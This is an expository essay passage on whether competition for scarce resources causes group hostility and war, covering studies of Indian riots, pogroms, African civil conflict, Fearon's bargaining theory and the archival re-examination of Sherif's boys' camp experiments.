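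A link between concern for the country and ethnic hostility supports a version of realistic conflict theory in which groups, rather than individuals, compete. The support is weaker when the concern is cultural, because two languages in one town do not compete for a scarce resource as two villages might compete for a well, unless each side believes that only one language can survive.

Comparisons between countries test the group version more directly. START's *Competition over resources leads to intergroup conflict* (2012), a research summary, describes a 1995 study by the sociologist Lincoln Quillian. In survey data from twelve countries, he found more prejudice where the economy was poor and the minority or immigrant population was relatively large. But twelve countries is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their economies. Data for 2002 to 2016, summarized in The Conversation,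 fit his account badly, because Eastern Europeans reported the highest levels of threat although their countries had relatively few immigrants. Many of them described the threat as economic, so their beliefs about competition may have mattered more than the number of competitors.

Tracking opinion within countries as conditions change avoids some of these problems. *Public Opinion on Immigration* finds that after the 2008 recession, opinion became slightly more negative in the countries that suffered most, with a somewhat stronger shift on questions about the economic benefits of immigration. People seem to have connected the recession with immigrants to some extent, but most did not change their view of them much.

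French fishermen once blockaded a port used by a British ferry, a case closer to Sherif's camps. START reports that the passengers were more aggressive toward the French when the blockade actually affected them, and also when they perceived a conflict. The passengers had lost a journey rather than a job, and unlike most unemployed people, they knew exactly who was responsible.

### When neighbors need each other

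If competition causes hostility between groups, a change in how two groups earn their living should change their relations. California is a rough example. In January 1852, Governor John McDougal praised Chinese immigrants and wanted more of them because the state was short of labor. In the 1860s the Central Pacific Railroad hired thousands. They finished the line in 1869, and the depression of the 1870s put many white men out of work. The Workingmen's Party then won votes with the slogan "The Chinese must go," and in 1882 Congress barred Chinese laborers from entering the country.

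The timing fits the theory, and so does an apparent exception. McDougal's successor, John Bigler, attacked Chinese immigration only a few months after McDougal had praised it, when white and Chinese miners were already looking for the same gold. But several things changed in California at once, including the number of Chinese residents and what politicians stood to gain from abusing them.

Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, found a better comparison in India. Suppose a Hindu weaver earns 10 coins a year. If a Muslim weaver opens a shop next door and takes half his customers, he would gain 5 a year by driving the newcomer out. But if the Muslim neighbor is a merchant who ships his cloth to Arabia, driving him out would close that market and cut the weaver's income from 10 to 5. He might still rob the merchant of goods worth 8, but by the second year he would have lost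 more than he stole. According to Jha, such a peace lasts only if the weaver cannot copy or steal what makes the merchant useful, and if the merchant shares some of the profit.

Muslim traders in India's medieval ports met these conditions for centuries. The pilgrimage to Mecca created a vast textile market that only Muslims could enter, and Hindus could not seize or reproduce the network of pilgrims. Because any Muslim could join the trade, merchants competed with one another and could not keep all the profit.

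Jha then counted Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had broken the Muslim advantage in shipping. About 10 percent of the 59 former medieval ports had at least one riot, compared with 42 percent of 476 other towns. After adjusting for geography and history, he estimated that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. The ports were poorer than other towns and had slightly larger Muslim populations, both of which people often expect to make riots more likely.

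Traders may have chosen towns that were already tolerant. To deal with this, Jha used the shape of the old coastline, because ships needed shelter from the monsoon and would have preferred a good inlet whatever the locals thought of Muslims. Towns that became ports because of their inlets were about as peaceful as other ports. Ports that later silted up also stayed peaceful, so the peace did not depend on continuing trade. Jha thinks the peace survived through guilds, charities and customs that trade had created.

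Some of the difference in rioting between medieval ports and other Indian towns may come from being on the coast. Six of the 59 ports had a riot, compared with nine of the 53 towns that had good natural harbors but did not become medieval ports. However, Jha also compared coastal towns with one another and still found a large effect.

Riots were more common where Hindus and Muslims competed for the same customers. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from the old port of Surat, was the seat of Muslim rulers, and artisans of both religions competed for the court's business. The two cities have similar shares of Muslims, but in 2002 riots in Ahmadabad lasted 24 days and killed more than 324 people, while Surat had a reputation as an "oasis of peace." Towns with Mughal mints, which were also centers of royal patronage, were nearly twice as prone to riots as other towns.

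This kind of peace doesn't require everyone to like each other. In Surat in 2007, a man told Jha that he had been refused an apartment in a mostly non-Muslim area because he was Muslim, but was welcomed once he explained that he was a Bohra, a member of a Muslim trading community with long ties to the city. Working together seems to have created trust in the Bohras without removing prejudice against Muslims in general.

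### Debts in the Pale of Settlement

Minorities have often been victims of violence even when they were economically useful. In the Russian Empire, most Jews had to live in the Pale of Settlement, which covered much of what is now Belarus, Lithuania, Moldova, Poland and Ukraine. The law barred them from farming in most of the Pale. By 1897, 92 percent of the Pale's grain traders and 37 percent of its moneylenders were Jewish, while 70 percent of working people were peasants, hardly any of them Jewish. The groups did different work and relied on each other, so by Jha's reasoning they should have lived in peace.

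Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, divided the Pale into 576 squares and recorded whether each had a pogrom, a mob attack on Jews, in each year from 1800 to 1927. The chance in an average square was about half a percent a year. A crop failure alone did not raise it, and even the famine of 1891, the empire's worst, brought no wave of pogroms. But during political turmoil, such as after the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881 or during the revolutions, a local crop failure added 2.9 percentage points to the risk, and a jump in grain prices added 3.8.

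Most of the increase came in places where Jews dominated lending and the grain trade. Grosfeld and colleagues estimated that when turmoil, a local crop failure and high grain prices coincided, the risk of a pogrom was 12.5 percent where all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish, and zero where the Jewish share was lowest. Pogroms were no more common where more of the tailors, cobblers or dealers in other goods were Jewish.

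They explain this with debt. In an ordinary bad year, a moneylender postponed or forgave a peasant's debt because he expected to do business with him for years. After the tsar's assassination, peasants feared that the new tsar would bring back serfdom, and a lender could no longer count on next year's harvest. He asked for the money at once, and the peasant could not pay. Like Jha's weaver, the peasant had left the other man alone while their future dealings were worth more than anything he could gain by violence, and now there might be none.

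Scapegoating fits these facts poorly, since a mob looking for someone to blame would have had no reason to wait for political turmoil or to spare towns where Jews worked as cobblers. Simple competition also fits poorly, because peasants and lenders were not competing for the same jobs or land. Lenders may have settled in places that were more or less hostile than others, which could distort the result, but Grosfeld and colleagues found no sign that Jews were more likely to lend money in places with earlier anti-Jewish violence or antisemitic publishing. The evidence on turmoil is weaker, because most of the pogroms came in three waves and so it rests on only a few episodes. After 1917 the state also collapsed, and rioters had less to fear from the police, though the results hold for the earlier waves too.

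Realistic conflict theory fits the pogroms only in a broad form. Lender and peasant had a real conflict over a debt, since any money one kept was lost to the other. This is closer to Sherif's idea that relations between groups depend on how each group's pursuit of its goals affects the other's than to Sumner's picture of hungry neighbors. It is also a reason to doubt that general hardship makes people hate outsiders. Hardship seems to lead to violence when it leaves people who once depended on each other able to gain only at each other's expense, and perhaps also when someone persuades them that this has happened.

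Even then, economic conflict explains the violence better than it explains the hatred. Many rioters believed that Jews murdered Christian children for their blood, and parents had taught their children to despise Jews in good years as well as bad. Antisemitism was common across the Pale throughout the century, but in most places and years it did not lead to a pogrom.

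## Scarce resources and armed conflict, studied from 2004

A pogrom could begin in a single town after a bad harvest. Researchers who study civil war ask whether shortages can also start nationwide fighting between governments and organized rebels.

In the 1990s the best-known scholar to argue that scarcity contributes to violence was Thomas Homer-Dixon, a political scientist at the University of Toronto. Dabelko recalls in *The Environmental Factor* that in 1994 the journalist Robert Kaplan, writing in the *Atlantic Monthly*, compared Homer-Dixon to George Kennan, who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union. In *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict*, Homer-Dixon (1994) reported on an international research project into shortages of renewable resources, above all water, forests and fertile land. He concluded that these shortages were already contributing to violence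 in many parts of the developing world, and he expected much more of it in the coming decades. He thought the violence would usually be scattered, persistent and confined to one country, with few wars between countries.

Homer-Dixon also argued that shortages lead people to demand more of their government while making it less able to respond, so the state may break apart or turn authoritarian. Sumner had imagined hungry neighbors fighting over supplies. Homer-Dixon added that neighbors may also fight because the state can no longer stop them.

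The Norwegian researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch objected that the project had mostly studied places that had both scarcity and violence. Studying ten droughts that ended in fighting can show how a drought might lead to war, but not how many droughts passed without fighting. In *The Environment and Violent Conflict*, Schwartz, Deligiannis and Homer-Dixon defended the project's methods. Case studies are a sensible way to look for a mechanism, but Gleditsch was right that they can't show how often it operates.

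### Rain and civil war in Africa

Poor countries have more civil wars, but comparing countries doesn't show whether poverty causes war, because war also burns crops and frightens off investors. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) therefore studied economic downturns caused by low rainfall, which war cannot affect. In the median African country, farmers irrigate only 1 percent of the cropland, so a dry year hurts the whole economy.

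They studied 41 countries south of the Sahara from 1981 to 1999. A country counted as in conflict in any year when fighting between the government and an armed opponent killed at least 25 people. Across all countries and years, this happened 27 percent of the time. They first found that when rainfall fell by a fifth from one year to the next, a fairly ordinary swing in the region, economic growth fell by about one percentage point. Then they estimated how conflict responded to the part of growth that rain predicted. By their estimate, a five-point drop in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 points, which would take a typical country from 27 percent to about 40.

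That is a very large effect, but it extrapolates from the evidence, because rain seldom changed growth by close to five points. For an ordinary swing in rainfall, the same estimates imply an increase of only two or three points in the likelihood of conflict. Miguel and colleagues also acknowledged that rain was a somewhat weak predictor of growth.

The effect was about the same in richer and poorer countries and in more and less democratic ones, and it was no larger in countries with more ethnic groups. If hard times led to war by setting ethnic groups against each other, diverse countries should suffer more. But the estimate for ethnic diversity was imprecise, so it is only weak evidence against that idea. Miguel and colleagues thought that bad years make it easier for militias to recruit young men without work, and that weak states cannot stop them. Their data left out fighting that didn't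 involve a government, such as clashes between herding peoples in northern Kenya, though such fighting is closest to what Sherif had in mind.

In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the earlier article, Ciccone (2011) objected to its use of the change in rainfall from the year before to measure a bad year. If a country that normally gets 1,000 millimeters has a very wet year with 1,400 and then a normal one, rainfall drops by 29 percent without a drought. When Ciccone used the amount of rain instead, he found that the result depended on a strange pattern, in which conflict was more likely two years after a wet year. It was not significantly more likely after a dry one. When he extended the data to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict.

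Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011) that their findings held up when they predicted growth from the amount of rain rather than its change from the year before, that Ciccone had given no theoretical reason to prefer the amount, and that rain had affected growth less since 2000. The last point is a fair defense, because if rain no longer affects incomes much, its failure to predict war is little evidence about whether incomes matter. But it also means that the newer data cannot support their original claim. There is also a case for measuring change, since a farmer who borrowed to buy cattle in a wet year may experience an ordinary year as a loss. That is a guess, and national rainfall figures are too crude to test it. Ciccone thought that finding any effect of rain would require more local data.

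### Heat, and an argument among meta-analysts

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, extended the question from African rain to climate and violence worldwide. They combined 60 quantitative studies from fields including archaeology and criminology. They measured climate changes in standard deviations, which reflect how much the weather in a place usually varies. In an African country, one standard deviation of warming is about 0.4°C over a whole year. For each standard deviation toward hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, they estimated median increases of 4 percent in violence between individuals and 14 percent in conflict between groups. Their later review, *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2014), estimated increases of 2.4 percent in violence between individuals and 11.3 percent in conflict between groups for temperature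 alone.

These findings are about weather, and their bearing on scarcity is less clear. Some of the studies linked a single hot month in an American county to more violence between individuals, but one hot month doesn't leave people there short of food. If heat makes people violent in some other way, such as by making them irritable, then part of the link between climate and conflict has nothing to do with competition for resources.

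The combined estimates met strong opposition. *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014), a commentary by 26 researchers including Ciccone and Gleditsch, criticized how a companion review that had reported the same convergence chose and combined its studies. Averaging results makes sense only if the studies estimate roughly the same thing, and droughts, floods and hot months may affect violence in different ways. After correcting some of these problems, Buhaug and colleagues called the research results to date "mixed and inconclusive."

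Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling Climate-Conflict Meta-Analyses*, replied that their critics had misclassified several studies and made coding and statistical errors. They reported that correcting these gave findings in line with the original ones, but neither side persuaded the other.

Five years later Burke and Buhaug sat on the same panel of 11 experts. According to an account by some of the panel's members in New Security Beat, Katharine Mach of Stanford and her colleague Caroline Kraan interviewed the experts separately, taking more than 900 pages of notes, and then brought them together in Palo Alto to find out where they agreed. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) report in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* that all 11 thought climate had affected armed conflict within countries. The experts judged poverty and weak states substantially more influential, and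 they remained very unsure how climate affects conflict.

The agreement carries more weight because the panel included people who had disagreed for years, though it is still an agreement about judgments. The experts were more worried about the future. Hendrix (2019), another member of the panel, described the past contribution of climate as relatively modest but reported an estimated five-fold increase in risk if the world warms by 4°C. No modern society has lived through warming on that scale, so the forecast is much less certain than the judgment about the past. Hulme's *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* criticized the study for not clearly separating climate from climate *change*. The distinction matters because Africa had droughts long before anyone burned coal, and a drought that contributes to a war may not have been caused by human activity.

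### Coffee, oil and the price of a fighter

Studies of income and war may disagree partly because more money can make people either less or more likely to fight. A man who earns 10 coins a day picking coffee will stay on the farm if a militia offers him 8. If the price of coffee collapses and the farm can pay only 6, the militia looks better. Economists call this the opportunity cost effect, because he now gives up less by fighting. But if the price of oil doubles and raises a nearby town's revenue from 100 to 200, an armed group that can extort a quarter of the town's budget will collect 50 instead of 25. This is the rapacity effect, which makes fighting more attractive when there is more to take.

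Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, looked for both effects in Colombia's long civil war, using changes in world prices. Growing coffee takes a lot of labor, while pumping oil takes very little. When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell, and violence increased more in municipalities that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, municipal revenue and violence both increased more in the oil region. According to Conexión INTAL (2015), an Inter-American Development Bank publication, the other goods they tested were sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco, which had the same pattern as coffee, and coal and gold, which had the same pattern as oil.

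The oil towns became more violent as they became richer, which is hard to explain if violence comes from poverty. They do fit a narrower meaning of scarcity, since two armed groups can each want all of a growing budget. Neither the coffee effect nor the oil effect depends on how the fighters feel about anyone, because the coffee picker who joins for the wage and the extortionist can both harm people purely as a means of getting money.

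By 2021, about 350 quantitative studies had examined commodity prices and conflict, and prominent ones had reached opposite conclusions. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) selected 46 natural experiments that compared how violence changed in places more and less exposed to a price change. On average, price changes made no difference to armed conflict, but this average combined effects that partly canceled out. Higher prices for labor-intensive crops reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil, and for minerals that people can dig up and carry off, increased it. This is good support for the pattern Dube and Vargas found in Colombia, and it suggests that the question of whether scarcity causes war is too vague to have one answer.

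### Herders who arrive before the harvest

Farmers and herders in Africa use the same land, so their relationship is closer to the rivalry between the Eagles and the Rattlers than the relationship between guerrillas and the people of an oil town they raid. McGuirk and Nunn (2024) explain the traditional arrangement in *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa*. In the wet season, farmers grow crops while herders graze their animals elsewhere. After the harvest, when the herders' own pastures are dry, they bring the animals onto the farmland. The two groups use the same fields at different times of the year, so neither takes anything from the other.

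When drought hits the herders' pastures, the grass can run out early, forcing them to move their animals before the farmers have harvested their crops. The competition is then zero-sum, because any millet the cattle eat is lost to the farmers.

To test this, McGuirk and Nunn divided Africa into a grid of about 10,000 cells and compared rainfall with violence between 1989 and 2018, according to Tufts Now (2025). Droughts in the herders' territory led to conflict in neighboring areas, mainly on farmland and in the wet season, when animals and crops needed the same fields at once. That timing is the most convincing part of the study, because if drought simply made herders desperate or angry, they should also fight in the dry season, when they are on the farmers' land every year anyway.

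McGuirk and Nunn found that irrigation projects reduced the effect, while other foreign aid did not. The effect was close to zero where herding peoples had a larger share of political power. Governments that include herders may negotiate routes and compensation before violence starts, though countries that share power may also be more peaceful for other reasons.

The herders tend to be Muslim and the farmers Christian. Tufts Now reports that their recent conflicts have taken on religious overtones and that some clashes involved religious militants. This looks like competition turning into enmity, as Sherif would predict. However, the data cover attacks, not attitudes, so they cannot show whether the farmers came to hate Muslims because of trampled crops or whether militants exploited an existing quarrel.

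### The wars over water that did not happen

Rivers ought to cause worse conflict than pastures, because a country upstream can leave the one downstream with much less water and no police force can stop it. Politicians and journalists have often predicted wars over water for that reason.

The geographer Aaron Wolf and his colleagues at Oregon State University tested the prediction by collecting reported dealings between countries that share a river. They found 1,831 between 1948 and 1999, of which 1,228 were cooperative and 507 were conflicts. Most of the conflicts were only verbal. Wolf counted only 37 violent disputes in roughly the same half century, 30 of them between Israel and one of its neighbors. Over the same period, governments signed about 150 water treaties.

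These figures cover relations between governments, so they leave out local violence, such as a villager being beaten at a well. They also count every treaty as cooperation, including unfair ones. The 1959 treaty between Egypt and Sudan, for example, divided the usable flow of the Nile between them and left none for Ethiopia, where most of the water comes from. Still, if scarcity of an essential resource were enough to make countries fight, the record should show far more fighting.

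India and Pakistan divided the rivers of the Indus basin by treaty in 1960, and the treaty remained in force through their wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. India suspended its participation in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. Hostility over a matter other than water made the two countries compete for a resource they had been sharing, whereas in realistic conflict theory competition causes the hostility.

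### Why there is nearly always a better deal than war

Countries that distrust each other have a good reason to sign treaties about rivers because fighting is expensive. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this point to make an argument that changed how political scientists think about war. Both sides know beforehand that they will lose something in a war. Whatever settlement it ends in, both would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. To explain a war, one therefore has to show what stopped them from making a deal, not just that they wanted the same land.

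Suppose two villages both claim a stretch of river worth 100. If they fight, the upper village has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and each village loses 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. On average, a fight leaves the upper village with 50 (60 less 10) and the lower village with 30 (40 less 10). Both should therefore accept any division that gives the upper village more than 50 but less than 70.

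| Upper village gets | Lower village gets | Upper village prefers this to fighting (50)? | Lower village prefers this to fighting (30)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | No | Yes |
| 55 | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| 65 | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| 75 | 25 | No loss, a gain of 25 | No |

Any division that gives the upper village between 50 and 70 is better for both villages than war. Political scientists call this the bargaining range. Its width is 20, the sum of the two villages' costs, so as long as fighting costs anything, there is some deal that both prefer. In Fearon's notation, the whole prize is worth 1, the stronger side wins with probability *p*, and the costs are *c*A and *c*B, so the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. The deal need not be fair, because a village with better fighters gets more water even when nobody fights.

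The range remains when the river becomes more valuable. If drought doubles its worth to 200 and the costs stay the same, the upper village can expect 110 from a fight and the lower village 70, so both can accept any division that gives the upper village between 110 and 130. But the range now covers a tenth of the prize, down from a fifth, so a smaller mistake about who would win is enough to miss it. In Dube and Vargas's two routes to violence, rising oil revenue makes the prize larger and falling wages lower the cost of fighting. If the cost to each village falls from 10 to 5 while the river is worth 100, the range shrinks to between 55 and 65. Either change makes peace more fragile, but neither explains a war by itself.

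The argument assumes that the parties do not enjoy gambling and that the good can be divided. Some goods, such as a throne or a holy site, look indivisible, but Fearon points out that people can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible goods are not a separate cause of war. In the river example, a lottery that gave the upper village a 60 percent chance of everything would be worth 60 to it and 40 to the other village. Both would prefer that to fighting, but it is difficult to get the loser to accept the result.

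### Secrets and bluffs

Deals can fail when each side knows something the other does not. Suppose the lower village has secretly bought rifles and thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, so it now expects 55 from a fight. The upper village doesn't know about the rifles and still expects 50. No division of 100 can give both villages as much as they expect from fighting, because 55 and 50 add up to 105.

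The lower village could show its rifles to the other side and ask for a better deal, but then the upper village would post more guards and the rifles would be less useful. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not just tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation would have given away the plan. The Russians refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

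The villages can also fail to agree when they know exactly who would win. Suppose the upper village doesn't know how much its neighbor minds fighting. There is an even chance that the lower village counts the harm of fighting as 2, in which case it will let the upper village have up to 62, and an even chance that it counts the harm as 30, in which case it will let the upper village have up to 90. It will accept a demand for 62 in either case. A demand for 90 succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a fight, which is worth 50 to the upper village, so it brings 70 on average. An upper village that cares only about water should therefore demand 90 and accept an even chance of war. Asking the neighbor first doesn't help, because a village that dreads fighting has reason to deny it.

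Something like this happened in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia could have made the warning believable by doing something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as mobilizing its army. But as Fearon notes, a step risky enough to be convincing can itself cause the war.

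### Promises that nobody can keep

Even perfect information doesn't guarantee a deal. Suppose the two villages will need the river for the next ten years, the water is worth 100 a year, and whoever wins a fight keeps all of it from then on. The upper village would win 60 percent of the time this year, but it is building a fort that would raise this to 90 percent from next year.

If the lower village fights now, it can expect 40 percent of 1,000, less 10 in costs, or 390. If it waits, the upper village can give it at most all of this year's water, worth 100. After that, the upper village can offer barely more than the lower village would get from a fight it will probably lose, which is 10 percent of 900, less 10, or 80. Waiting is worth at most 180, so the lower village should attack now.

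Both villages would still do better by splitting the water 60 to 40 every year than by fighting today. The upper village would get 600 and the lower village 400, compared with the 590 and 390 they can expect from a fight. But in the second year, the upper village would get 540 over the remaining nine years by keeping its promise and 800 by fighting. Both villages can work this out in advance, so the lower village can't rely on the promise.

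In this account, both sides are honest, and each knows what the other wants and that the other would like to avoid the losses of fighting. "Lack of trust arises here from the situation," Fearon writes. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns could have spared the islands, but they refused because they believed he would use them to demand more. The Winter War followed, which Fearon thinks both countries clearly wanted to avoid.

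A similar problem arises if attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose the upper village would win 75 percent of the time if it struck first and 45 percent if its neighbor did. The upper village will hold back only if it gets at least 65, and the lower village only if it gets at least 45. These add up to 110, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this often causes a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

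The two sides can still avoid war. A court or a strong government can enforce the promise, which is one reason villages inside a working state seldom go to war. Enforcement might be part of why conflict between herders and farmers nearly disappears where herders share power, since a place in government gives a group some means of making others keep their word. The rising side can also give up some of its new strength, and in the example the upper village would do well to stop building the fort. The weaker side may accept its decline if it would lose enough by fighting. Ethiopia began building a huge dam on the Blue Nile in 2011, and Egypt, which depends on the river, could see that a full reservoir would weaken its position. Egypt protested and threatened for years, but Ethiopia opened the dam in September 2025 without a war.

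Fearon later acknowledged in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that this explanation of long wars has difficulty accounting for why many of them end in negotiated settlements. If neither side could trust the other's promises at the beginning, it is hard to see why they would after years of killing each other, unless the fighting has changed something else.

The arithmetic does not require the parties to be states, or even human, or to hate each other. Fearon assumed that they do not enjoy fighting for its own sake, but one can add hatred to the example by supposing that each village values hurting the other. If each values it at 5, its loss from fighting in effect falls from 10 to 5, and the range narrows to between 55 and 65, exactly as it did when the losses from fighting were smaller. Hatred can therefore make a war more likely, but it rules out every deal only when the two villages' combined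 pleasure in the fight is worth at least as much as their combined loss of 20.

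## The camp archives reopened, 2010 to 2018

Fearon's villages can end up at war because nobody above them will enforce a bargain, whereas the boys in Sherif's camps were always under the researchers' authority. Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, credits the social psychologist Michael Billig with pointing out in 1976 that each camp held three groups: two teams of boys and the researchers who ran the place. The researchers chose the teams and the prizes, set the mealtimes, and decided whether a raid had any consequences. Explaining why the Rattlers and the Eagles fought therefore requires knowing what the researchers did, and for decades almost all the evidence about that came from their own publications.

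Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist and writer, spent three days in May 2010 interviewing O. J. Harvey, who had organized Robbers Cave as Sherif's graduate student. She then worked through Sherif's papers at the University of Akron, including sound recordings that Sherif and colleagues had lacked the time to use in their first report. She also traced some of the campers, by then around seventy years old, and published *The Lost Boys* in 2018. Much of the new material concerned the abandoned camp of 1953. Humphreys (2022), reviewing the book, quotes Perry as saying that the unpublished files on that camp take up almost as much space as those on Robbers Cave.

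### The boys who would not fight

Sherif meant the 1953 camp to be the decisive experiment. He took 24 boys to Middle Grove, near Saratoga Springs in upstate New York. As in 1949, his staff let the boys make friends and then put the friends on opposite teams, the Panthers and the Pythons, with tents on different sides of the site. In The Art of Manliness podcast interview *The Untold Story Behind the Famous Robbers Cave Experiment*, Perry says the boys resented losing their friends and watched the men closely for clues about why they had done it. One boy asked what the microphones in the mess hall rafters were for.

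The teams competed at baseball and tug-of-war for a trophy and a set of knives. Tempers rose during the games, but afterwards the boys gave three cheers for the losers and shook hands. When one winning team praised its opponents' sportsmanship, the team's senior counselor, who was one of the researchers, called the boys "soft." Sherif grumbled in his notebook about the "American sportsmanship norm," according to *Them and Us* (2018), a Dublin Review of Books essay on Perry's book. The staff adjusted the scores to keep the contest close, as they did again the next year, and both teams accused them of favoritism.

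The researchers then tried to make each team believe that the other had wronged it. They messed up the belongings in a tent and waited for the owners to blame the other team, but each time the quarrel died down. On the night they announced the winners, one researcher wrecked a team's tent, breaking things and trampling dirt through it. One team swore it had not done this, and the other team believed it.

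A rumor spread among the boys that the camp was an experiment and that the men expected them to fight, and one boy confirmed it by finding a staff notebook full of observations about how the groups were reacting. *Camps, conflict and collectivism* (Reicher and Haslam, 2014) summarizes the unpublished notes of Herbert Kelman, a psychologist on the staff. The harder the researchers pushed for conflict, the more the boys suspected the men of setting them against each other, and the closer the two teams became. Sherif concluded that pushing further would only strengthen the suspicion, and he ended the study.

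The only serious fight at Middle Grove was between adults. According to the Dublin Review of Books, a drunken Sherif went for his colleague Marvin Sussman, whom he blamed for the poor results, and Harvey stopped them by threatening both with a makeshift club. Some of the staff had already objected to the sabotage. One of them told Perry in 2012 that the study should have been like watching a rat in a maze without pushing it.

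In their 1961 book, Sherif and colleagues dealt with all this in two sentences, writing that the study had to stop because the boys had attributed the friction to the camp administration. This is accurate, but it leaves out that the boys were right. Elsewhere Sherif was less candid. Bazar writes that he at first acknowledged that the boys saw through the experiment, but in later accounts blamed "unfavorable conditions" and "errors in judgment." Frances Cherry had pointed out the change in a 1995 book, after reading his footnotes carefully, so part of the story was available before anyone opened the boxes in Akron.

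The 1961 book also gives an incomplete explanation of the design of Robbers Cave. Sherif and colleagues wrote that they dropped the opening stage, in which boys made friends before the staff divided them, because the two earlier camps had already shown that boys would give up such friends for a new group. Perry counts the same change among the steps Harvey took to keep the events of 1953 from happening again. Both reasons may be true, but a reader who knows only the published one will see the change as a simplification, though it probably made hostility more likely.

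### Robbers Cave with the staff put back in

Perry says that after Middle Grove, Harvey and another student, Jack White, agreed to try again on the condition that Sherif was not in charge. They had little money left and about four staff, down from a dozen. Harvey told her that Sherif had a distinct script in mind and that his own job was to deliver it.

The published plan set many requirements for the boys but mentions athletic ability only as something to balance between the groups. According to Perry, Harvey deliberately chose good athletes when he watched boys in the playgrounds of Oklahoma City. He and Sherif reasoned that athletes would compete harder, identify more with their team and be readier to disparage the other one. If so, the researchers picked the boys at Robbers Cave because they would be easy to turn against each other, and we can infer less from its result about boys in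 general.

The staff also stopped at least one friendly gesture. Perry found in the notes that a boy asked whether the other group could come to his birthday party. The staff told him the others were busy, and the uninvited group could hear the party in the mess hall. Sherif's plan had mentioned a shared birthday party as an example of contact that would do little for groups that were already hostile. By refusing the boy's request, the staff gave up a chance to see whether such a party could prevent hostility before it developed.

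Sherif and colleagues wrote that when the Eagles took down the Rattlers' flag, somebody suggested burning it and a boy called McGraw "found matches." Perry writes that the staff supplied the matches for flag burning, but she doesn't say in that article which burning she means or how she knows. The two accounts may not conflict, since a boy could have found matches that an adult had left lying around. Even if the staff did supply the matches, the idea of burning the flag could have come from the boys. The researchers wrote that the first flag burning, which set off most of what followed, spared them the trouble of inventing frustrations, but that would be untrue if one of them handed over the matches.

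The Rattlers' night raid also looks different in Perry's account. Mason, the Eagles' leader, complained that the raiders had tried to blind him with a light, which the 1961 book mentions in passing was the flash of a staff camera. Perry asks what the boys would have made of an adult who came along on the raid, watched them turn over beds and took pictures. She found that the Eagles afterwards asked their counselor to have the Rattlers penalized and disqualified, but the men, the only authority in the park, ignored the request. The next morning the Eagles wrecked the Rattlers' cabin. (They had also wanted to strike back during the night, so a penalty might not have satisfied them.) The Rattlers' counselor kept his own boys from charging off in reply by suggesting that the Eagles might have planned the mess to make the Rattlers fail cabin inspection. This prevented a fight but gave the boys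 a worse opinion of their rivals.

The archive does not change the explanation for the Eagles' win. Harvey told Perry that the staff let them win so that the group would not fall apart, which is the reason the researchers had published in 1961. The manipulation surprises people mainly because textbooks left it out.

Sherif and colleagues conceded that even an adult's silence could influence what the boys did, and that they had not eliminated this influence. To limit it, they had instructed staff not to lead the boys, take nicknames or show off any skill that might make them popular. Yet two former Rattlers, Bill Snipes and Ovis Smith, told Perry that a man in their canoe drew a gun and shot two snakes that had hold of a frog. By her account, the boys named their group in honor of the shooting. The published diary of the Rattlers' first week mentions a rattlesnake but no shooting.

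The observers' notes are also biased. In written guidance quoted in the Dublin essay, Sherif told the observers to keep the hypothesis for each stage in mind so that their observations would not be "hodgepodge." Several former campers remembered a bully among the Rattlers called Red, whom the others eventually shunned until he came back contrite. He appears in some of the notes but hardly at all in the published account. A single bully is the sort of explanation Sherif wanted to rule out, and observers looking for the effects of competition could easily treat him as noise, especially on about three hours of sleep a night, as the magazine This Land reported.

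### What the parents and the boys knew

Bazar reports that parents learned from forms, letters and meetings that researchers were running the camp, and were promised a "wholesome cooperative living experience." Nobody told them that the researchers intended to turn the boys against each other. Perry compared the letters from the three camps and thought that Sherif got better at being vague. She says that the parents did not know it was an experiment, while Bazar's account suggests that they knew it was research of some kind. This difference matters little for consent, because either way the parents weren't told about the danger.

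The boys knew less, and nobody told them afterwards that they had been in an experiment. Many learned this only when Perry contacted them some sixty years later, and she had to explain what Sherif had not.

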